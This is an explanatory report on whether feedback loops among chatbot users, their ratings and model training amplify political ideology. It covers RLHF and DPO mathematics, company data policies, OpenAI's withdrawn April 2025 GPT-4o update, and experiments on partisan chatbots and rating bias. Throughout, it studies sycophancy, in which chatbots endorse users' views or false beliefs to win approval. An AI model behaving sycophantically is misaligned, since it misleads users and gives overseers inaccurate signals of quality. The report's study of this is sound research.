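# Feedback loops between chatbot users, user feedback and model outputs, and whether they amplify political ideology

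## What is the feedback loop, and when does it amplify ideology?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about politics, and the answers can influence what they think. Users influence the chatbots in turn, because companies can use their ratings, choices and conversations to adjust later answers. When both influences operate, they form a feedback loop in which a change in the answers shifts users' views, and that shift leads to further changes in the answers. Researchers want to know whether such a loop could make chatbots or their users more partisan, or pull everyone towards the same opinions. Most of the individual links have some experimental support, but no known study has traced a political shift through the whole loop in a chatbot that the public uses.

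In one round of the loop, a user might ask whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The chatbot offers two answers, one stressing lost jobs and the other stressing higher pay, and the user picks the second because it is closer to what they already believe. The company adds that choice to its training data, along with many others like it, and the next version of the chatbot stresses higher pay more often. Someone with no firm view then asks the new version the same question. Another round begins if the answer changes that person's opinion and the new opinion affects which answers they pick later.

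### How a chatbot learns from its users

Developers build a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. Before any user has rated its answers, either stage can give the model a partisan slant, meaning that its answers favour one political side through their position, emphasis or selection of facts.

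Developers use ratings in preference training. A preference signal is any sign of what users like that a company can use, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or continued use of the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these signals to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate higher. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

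Both methods normally include regularization, a constraint that keeps the new model close to a reference model, often the version from just before preference training. This limits how much one round of ratings can change the chatbot's answers, including those about politics.

Users may rate an answer highly because it is accurate or because they like what it says. The rating does not show which, so preference training rewards both alike. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view because it is the user's view. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable in this way.

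It also matters who rates the answers. Companies can pay people to compare answers under written instructions, in which case the general public's opinions do not directly affect the model. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much weight companies give to ordinary users' reactions. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models.

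### Four routes round the loop

The quickest route involves no training. With each new question, a chatbot receives everything the user has already typed in the conversation, and some products also draw on a memory of past conversations. Changing answers according to what the system knows or infers about the user is called personalization. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, through an hours-long session with ChatGPT about his midterm ballot. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and later that he is "left" on immigration. Each statement then became part of the input for the chatbot's later descriptions of candidates. Johnson called ChatGPT "just kind of a people pleaser". Batista worries that the answers in such sessions reinforce an existing lean: "So you leave more confident,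 without necessarily learning more about the world."

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found evidence that memory has an effect of this sort in a live product. In the audit, 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and with memory off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (SD), a small shift equal to a tenth of the normal spread in the answers' slant. Because Democrats and Republicans received answers that leaned in opposite directions, memory could separate people even though they all use the same model.

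A slower route is retraining on everyone's ratings. The company combines feedback across political groups (pooled feedback) and releases one new version to all its users. Any change in that version's overall political lean reaches every user, so it would probably make people more alike. The lean would follow the views of the people who give feedback, who may not be representative of the public. Pooled feedback could still drive political groups apart, because a model can learn from a mixed audience to agree with whoever is asking. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party named in every example. One model then gave the two parties different answers fairly often, while another barely did so.

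If each company instead learns mainly from a politically distinct audience, political sorting, in which people of different politics choose different chatbots, would make the models diverge and could make their users diverge too. Törnberg and colleagues set out three conditions for this divergence to reinforce itself. Political identity must affect which chatbot people choose. Each audience's feedback must produce lasting differences between the models that go beyond the specific training examples. Users must also notice those differences enough for them to affect later choices. The process can fail at any of these points, for example if people care more about price and quality than about politics, or if companies balance the feedback before using it.

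In the last route, people publish chatbot-written text online, and developers later collect some of it as pretraining data, without anyone having to rate it. If one model is very widely used, its usual framing of an issue becomes more common in the text that every company trains on. This would tend to make models more alike, and perhaps their readers too. In the extreme case, it could contribute to lock-in, a state in which one belief or set of values dominates and resists contrary evidence. This route is probably the slowest of the four, because the text has to wait for a new round of pretraining.

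### What counts as amplification

Amplification means that an initial political difference or lean grows because each round of influence feeds into the next.

If a chatbot's answers favour the left by the same amount in every version, that may be a serious fault, but the lean is not being amplified. Even a change between versions is not enough to show a feedback loop, because companies alter their products for their own reasons. Johnson recalled that ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics with him, but by September 2026 it was willing to. A decision at OpenAI would explain that as well as user feedback would.

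Persuasion, in which a chatbot's answers change users' opinions, is one link in the feedback loop. Even if a chatbot persuades a million people, there is no feedback loop unless their new opinions alter later answers.

Polarization is growth in the distance between political groups, and it has many causes unrelated to chatbots. A feedback loop can also amplify a political lean without increasing polarization. If a shared model and all of its users drift in the same direction, the groups may end up as far apart as before, or closer together.

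An older debate about social media had the same confusions. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, looked at recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. They found that researchers had defined "filter bubble" in so many ways that their results could not be compared. They proposed instead measuring what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. A loop exists if each of these affects the next. They insisted that what people think has to change, and questioned whether there is a problem if it doesn't.

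That requirement may be too strict for chatbots. In the process that Törnberg and colleagues describe, two chatbots can drift apart and become more partisan without any user's opinions changing, because people only change which chatbot they use. Whether that is harmful depends on how much people's reading affects their beliefs, which Stray and colleagues wanted tested.

### A worked example of loop gain

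When a political shift goes once around the loop, the loop gain is the fraction of it that comes back to where it started. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a company makes a lasting change to its fine-tuning data that moves the chatbot's answers 1 unit towards one party. Users who read the answers move by half as much, 0.5, and their preference signals move by half of that, 0.25. Training then passes on 0.4 of that movement, so the next version's answers shift by a further 0.1. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

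That extra 0.1 passes through the loop again and adds 0.01, then 0.001, and so on. The total settles at 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11 units. Of this, 1 unit is a constant lean that the company caused, and only 0.11 is amplification.

For any gain g between 0 and 1, an initial shift s settles at s/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the shift and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, so a modest error in measuring a strong loop's gain would greatly change the predicted shift. At a gain of 1 or above, the shift doesn't settle. With a gain of 1.2 and an initial shift of 1 unit, successive rounds add 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 units, and the growth continues until something limits it. Stray and colleagues listed some likely limits for recommender systems: people have limited time, they also listen to friends and family, and a system may have a built-in step that keeps its content varied. Regularization could similarly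 limit the growth in chatbots.

The gain can also be negative. If users dislike the new slant and rate it lower, the next version moves back towards the original position. With a gain of −0.1, the initial shift of 1 unit settles at about 0.91.

Because the effects of the links multiply, one very weak link keeps the whole loop weak. Finding some effect at every link therefore does not establish a strong loop, or even a complete one. Stray and colleagues made this point about recommender systems, where experiments had demonstrated each link somewhere, but the effects were often small and the measures did not match. The chatbot evidence has the same problem. The 0.10 SD in the Princeton audit is a share of the spread in the slant of answers. To multiply it by an effect on voters' opinions, researchers would first need to know how far a given change in slant moves a reader.

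Gain doesn't measure speed either. A round that runs through a conversation can take minutes, while one that runs through retraining isn't complete until the next version of the model is released.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The Center for Information Technology Policy cites two figures for the share of US adults who have used AI for election information, 8% and 40%, and says the answer depends on how the question is asked.

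The lower figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October 2026. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of adults "are using" AI chatbots "for information related to the 2026 elections". This wording is narrow because it covers only chatbots, one set of elections, and use at the time of the survey. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and the 8% amounts to 15% of those who do, according to a local news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Among the people asking about the elections, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is roughly 3% of all adults.

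The higher figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Princeton audit describes it as the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information, but does not quote the question they were asked. That description could cover earlier elections and tools other than chatbots, so the two percentages do not necessarily conflict.

Other polls show how much the wording matters. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in April, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Up to 44% therefore do so at least occasionally, but "politics" covers far more than one election. For *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters, which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. 15% named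 AI chatbots and 68% named news articles. Change Research asked about these intentions in May, months before most people would have looked at a ballot.

General chatbot use is much wider. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, found that 49% of adults ever use chatbots and 24% use them daily. It also found that 42% of all adults use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news. People in either group may well see political material without thinking of it as election research.

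Many people also read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In the same Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77% came across such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in an earlier Pew survey that the Princeton audit cites. A slant in those summaries could reach many people who have never asked a chatbot about an election.

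## What feedback do users give, and does it favour political agreement?

A user's reaction to a political answer can affect later answers only if the company records the reaction and uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists three kinds of reaction that the company looks at when it tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small group of users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Companies also keep the conversations, and several chatbots have a memory of what each user has told them.

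These records differ in how much they reveal. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement of one answer, but rating is optional, so the people who do it may not be typical. A choice between two answers gives the direct comparison that reward models and DPO usually need. Usage patterns cover everyone, including people who never rate anything, but they are harder to interpret. A person may keep typing because the subject interests them or because the first answer was no good. A conversation log is not itself a preference signal, but it can contain one, such as a reply of "thanks" or "that's wrong".

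ChatGPT's memory mainly affects the answers the same user gets later. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details and connected accounts such as Gmail. In some cases, users can mark a remembered source as relevant or not relevant. If a user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models. What someone tells ChatGPT about their politics could therefore end up in the training data for a model that everyone uses.

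### Which signals may enter training

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may currently train on ChatGPT conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it does not train on those from business accounts unless they opt in. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation attached to that rating.

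The table below sets out comparable rules at other companies. It draws on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for Grok, and Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025). The entry on ratings of Grok comes from a privacy policy quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, and the entry on feedback to Meta AI comes from Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025).

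| Chatbot | Ordinary conversations | Ratings and other feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini | Google may train on them while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on them if the user allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
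| Grok | Logged-in users can choose; people who don't log in grant full training rights where the law permits | The company may use thumbs ratings to develop and improve the service |
| Meta AI | Meta may train on messages that people share with its AI features | Facebook collects the feedback that people give to the AI |

It isn't always clear whether a company trains on users' chats with their consent or by default. Anthropic describes this training as something the user chooses to allow, but Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University that studies law and the internet, describes the same policy as a default that lasts until the user opts out.

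OpenAI may train on conversations that users rate even if they have opted out of training, which could matter for politics. If someone opts out but gives a thumbs-up only when ChatGPT agrees with them about immigration, the only new conversations of theirs that OpenAI may train on are ones where ChatGPT agreed with them.

Companies can also train models on conversations in ways that depend little on the user's preferences. Google employs reviewers who read some Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to improve its models.

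### What companies do not disclose

The policies describe what companies may do with feedback but contain little about what they actually do. King and colleagues concluded that the policies often lack essential information. Outsiders don't know how many ratings companies use in training, how the politics of the users who give them compares with the public's, or whether companies filter out political conversations first.

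The biggest unknown is how much weight companies give to user feedback. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's behaviour depends on which reward signals are used and how they are weighted, but it has not published the weights. If user approval counts for 1% of the total reward, even a strong preference among users for political agreement might hardly change the model, but at 30% the same preference could change it a good deal.

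Companies can also use the same thumbs-up for different purposes. They might use it to train a reward model, decide which of two finished versions to release, pick conversations for reviewers, or adjust the answers that one user receives. Nobody outside the companies therefore knows what fraction of a change in users' preference signals is passed on through training. The worked example of loop gain used 0.4 for this fraction.

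### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a GPT-4o update that user feedback probably helped to shape. The company withdrew the update in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

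The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on most offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions instead of live users. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several of them were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. The testers' impressions were the only reason to hold back the update, and the company decided to release it.

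The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage data, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

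OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much of the change came from ratings is unknown.

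User ratings helped to train the update, and then ratings and other user reactions from the A/B tests helped to justify releasing it. If users tend to like agreement, both steps favour it, and the tests are a poor check on the training.

The episode is good evidence that user feedback can help change a model that the public uses, but it doesn't show a partisan shift, because neither account includes any measurement of political answers. A more agreeable model might lean further left with left-wing users and further right with right-wing ones, while its average slant stayed the same. The change also lasted only days. User feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse it, as would happen in a loop with negative gain.

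### Choosing a chatbot from one's own side

Whether feedback favours political agreement depends on how much people care that a political answer shares their views. Researchers have tested this in several ways, but none of the tests used a company's own feedback data.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave people a choice between two fact-checking bots. Both ran on GPT 5.1, but the researchers restricted each to news outlets from one side of US politics and instructed it to reflect that side's principles. The 293 participants were recruited to be representative of US adults by age, gender and political affiliation. They saw only examples of the outlets each bot would use, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. They then used their chosen bot to check eight political headlines.

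Politics clearly affected which bot people chose. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Since about 36% of the sample was conservative, these figures imply that roughly a fifth of the left-leaning bot's users were conservatives.

People made this choice before reading any answers, so it reflects their opinion of the news outlets more than their opinion of the bots. Some of the conservatives and moderates who chose the left-leaning bot may have thought its sources were more reliable. People also couldn't choose a neutral bot, and one might have been the most popular option.

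Once people were using a bot, its politics made little difference to whether they accepted its verdicts. The evidence comes mainly from a separate experiment by He and colleagues, in which 412 people used both bots in random order and rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after using the bot. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points on average. The rise was slightly larger with a bot from the participant's own side, but the researchers considered the difference negligible. For false headlines, how close people felt the bot was to their own politics made no detectable difference. The main exception was that trust in true headlines favouring the other side rose less if the bot also seemed politically distant.

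This suggests that political preferences might show up more clearly in which chatbot people use than in how they react to each answer. The evidence on reactions to answers is indirect, because He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines and did not ask people to rate the answers as they would in ChatGPT.

### Rating answers that agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected ratings of AI answers about personal conflicts, not politics. In their first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which an online community had judged one person to be in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set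 up some chatbots to affirm the user and others not to.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, a difference of roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company could see these preferences as better ratings and more frequent use, and both would encourage it to make the chatbot more agreeable.

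It is uncertain how far this carries over to politics. Someone asking how a tax works may just want information, not the reassurance they may want after a quarrel with a friend. But some people are as attached to their political identity as to their reputation among friends. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) cite earlier work by Rathje and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic political conversations. For their own study, they asked 200 people to discuss three policy proposals with a chatbot: stronger content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

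Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" version was supportive but could gently raise concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" version prioritised agreement, even over accuracy. The baseline had no extra instructions. In separate tests with written questions, the baseline already agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

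After the policy discussions, people gave the objective version an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also rated it lower for trust and respect. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

If that pattern holds for commercial chatbots, users would rate a model lower if a company made it less agreeable than it is now, but would not rate it higher if the company made it much more agreeable. Ratings would then help preserve existing sycophancy more than increase it. The study was too small to settle this, with only about 50 people for each version. A company that collects millions of ratings could detect a much smaller preference, and reinforcement learning could exploit it.

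Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. Their instructions changed both how often the chatbot disagreed and how warmly it did so, and users might have rated a blunt answer lower for its tone even if they were open to its argument. The number of exchanges barely differed between versions, at 3.57 per discussion for the objective one and 3.38 for the baseline. Satisfaction ratings would have given a company reason to prefer the agreeable versions, but conversation length would not have. However, participants were in a paid study, so these lengths may not reflect how long they would have talked at home.

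### Neutral answers can also win approval

In contrast, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all of the 24 models tested as leaning towards Democratic views, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. As described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared the models' anonymized answers to questions on 30 political topics and judged their partisan slant.

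The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, gives the death penalty as an example. An earlier answer from an Alibaba model supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model acknowledged the uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides. People found the neutral answers less slanted, better and more trustworthy, and said they were more likely to consider using the model that produced them.

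Among Republicans, a preference for neutral answers is consistent with the idea that users reward agreement. If a model starts out on the left, a neutral answer is closer to their own views, so they could prefer it because it is fairer or because they disagree with it less. Democrats provide the better test, since neutrality moves the answers further from their side. Westwood and colleagues report a modest rise in Republicans' interest in using the models, and the Polarization Research Lab notes that the neutral instruction reduced perceived slant especially for Republicans. The overall increase in approval therefore doesn't show that committed partisans on both sides want neutrality.

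The study also asked people to look for slant, which may have made them care about it more than they would in ordinary use. The answers were also not tailored to their readers. A user who has told a chatbot their politics could receive an answer that favours their side and not notice the slant, because it matches what they already think.

A stronger test than any of these experiments would offer each person three answers, one favouring their own side, one favouring the other and one neutral, and record which they preferred. Together, the experiments make it likely that users dislike being contradicted by a chatbot, at least when it does so plainly. It is much less clear whether users prefer an openly partisan answer to a balanced one. Many people may dislike being contradicted and still be satisfied with a balanced answer, since it includes their own side's arguments and seldom tells them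 that they are wrong.

### What social media feeds suggest

Social media companies have used feedback from users to rank posts for much longer than chatbot companies have used it to train models, and researchers have measured the political results. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting how users would engage with them, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. Users answered questions about every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

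The political tweets that the algorithm selected were more partisan than the recent ones and more hostile towards the user's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Reading them made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Yet users said they did not prefer these tweets, so their stated preferences differed from what held their attention.

Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based list, but it may have included more content that agreed with the reader's existing views. By analogy, training a chatbot on usage patterns might make it more provocative, while training it on ratings might make it more pleasant but also more likely to take the user's side.

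In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed changes opinions by randomly assigning active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The researchers detected no effect on partisanship.

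Switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions. People who had used it were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This may explain why researchers found no change in political attitudes when they turned off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election, an experiment Bocconi University mentions in its account of the study.

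The X experiment shows that a feed can both increase engagement and shift opinions. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because users engaged with those posts or because of some other choice in the algorithm's design.

These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. A feed chooses from posts that other people have written, many of them angry, and arguments between users keep people replying. A chatbot writes the answer itself, usually to a question that the user chose to ask, and there are no political opponents in the conversation to provoke. A chatbot company can also set rules for how its chatbot discusses politics, whereas a social media company has less control over what its users post. A feed can respond to one user's clicks almost immediately,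 while a rating of a chatbot's answer usually affects the chatbot only after retraining.

A chatbot could have a stronger effect than a social media feed in one respect, because it can write an agreeable answer on any subject and change it as soon as the user objects. A feed can't rewrite a post to suit its reader, and it may contain nothing that fits a particular person's view of, say, their county's zoning rules.

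Meta has begun to connect its chatbot with its social media products. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use people's conversations with Meta AI to target advertising, and that people could avoid this only by not using the chatbot. According to Naidu, Facebook's revised privacy policy of December 2025 covers people's prompts, the answers they receive and the feedback they give, and allows Facebook to use these interactions to personalize what people see elsewhere on the platform.

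## How does training on user preferences make a model more agreeable?

People tend to rate a chatbot lower when it plainly contradicts them, and OpenAI suspected that user ratings had helped make GPT-4o too agreeable in April 2025. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training should have this effect. They traced how a bias in the people who compare answers passes into the reward model and then into the chatbot's behaviour. They define sycophancy only for questions in which the user reveals a false belief. Each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, and a model's sycophancy is the average share of its answers that agree.

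### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts that raters will choose answer A over answer B with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Solving for the difference in scores gives ln(P/(1 − P)), the "log-odds" of choosing A. When raters are evenly split, the difference is zero. If they choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer's score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

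### How the reward changes the model

Regularization ties the new model to the base model it started from, so Shapira and colleagues write the aim of training as maximizing

average reward − (1/β) × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the base model's. The number β sets the strength of the optimization. For a given question, the best possible solution gives each answer y the probability

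π_new(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight, e^(βr), that grows with its reward. It can't introduce an answer that the base model would never give, but it makes the high-scoring ones more common.

The main theorem follows from this formula. Let g be any measurable property of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Then

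change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance across the base model's answers is positive when g and the weight tend to be high together. So agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

When β is small, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, and the reward gap is the average reward for answers that agree with the user minus the average reward for answers that correct the user. If the gap is positive, agreement rises. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, so if a model almost never endorses a particular falsehood, training changes that rate little.

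Suppose the base model agrees half the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.4 more than every correcting one, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.4, or about 1.49. The odds rise from 1 to 1.49, so the model now agrees 1.49/2.49, or about 60%, of the time. With the same score gap, a model that initially agreed 5% of the time would reach only about 7%.

A larger β means more optimization pressure in Shapira and colleagues' formulas but less in DPO papers. In the DPO formula that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the reward r is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Rearranging this gives a weight of e^(r/β), so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. A β of 0.1 in a DPO paper corresponds to 10 in the formulas above.

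Average rewards can be a poor guide to the effect of strong optimization, because the exponential weight favours the very highest scores. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 training raises it from 50% to 58%. At β = 2, the few excellent corrections receive most of the weight, and training lowers agreement to 26%. Training can also increase agreement when corrections have the higher average reward, if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

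Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-N selection, which uses the reward model without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot writes N answers to a question, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β, and agreement rises if answers that agree with the user are common among the highest-scoring answers.

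### What happens if training is repeated

The theorems cover one round of training, but we can apply the same formula to further rounds. If the second version of the model starts from the first and the reward gap is still 0.4, training again multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.49, which raises the rate from 60% to 69%. A third round raises it to 77%, although raters would still choose agreement in only 60% of direct comparisons.

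Regularization doesn't prevent this if it only ties each version to the one before. Three rounds at β = 1 multiply an answer's probability by e^r three times, which is the same as one round at β = 3.

Agreement doesn't accumulate across versions if developers train each one from the same base model, because each then ends up at 60%. The accumulation also slows if the gap shrinks, as it might, for instance, if users tire of a chatbot that always takes their side. If the gap halves in every round, the gaps add up to no more than 0.8, and agreement never passes 69%. The gap also becomes harder to measure as agreement rises, because only pairs with one answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't give any information about it. The share of randomly drawn pairs that are mixed in this way falls from half at 50% agreement to about 35% at 77%.

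Even this accumulation is not a feedback loop, because the raters' preferences never change and the model is responding to a constant push.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias by pairing each agreeing answer with each correcting one, calculating the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and averaging over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the raters' preferences and there is enough data, this average equals the reward gap. A positive bias among raters then produces a positive gap, which makes the model more agreeable under weak optimization.

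Weak optimization can make a model less agreeable even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters would then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds would be about −0.1, because the formula gives the tenth answer a very low score to match its 1% win rate, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

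Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For example, people may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Shapira and colleagues showed that the reward gap is still at least the bias minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted preference probabilities and those probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a bias of 0.4, an average error of 0.02 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the gap is at least 0.18. With the same error and range of probabilities, a bias below 0.22 might produce no gap.

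Raters might favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since the belief is their own. They did not test this, but if they are right, a thumbs-up from a chatbot's user is a riskier signal than a judgement from a paid rater who had no part in the conversation.

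### What Shapira and colleagues found in experiments

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from factual benchmarks including TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, adding "but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

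For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The smallest, based on DeBERTa-v3, has about 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other two have 3 billion and 7 billion.

Agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across the three reward models. For most prompts, the reward models scored correcting answers higher. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, so some of the measured gap could come from the reward models scoring encouraging language higher.

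The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They applied best-of-N selection to a version of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned but had not undergone RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They plotted the size of these changes but did not give numbers, so the experiment is better evidence for the predicted direction of change than for its size.

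They also compared the same Llama model with a version that had been through reinforcement learning, and found the second more sycophantic. Both were existing public models, so this comparison can't show whether the reward gaps they had measured caused the increase.

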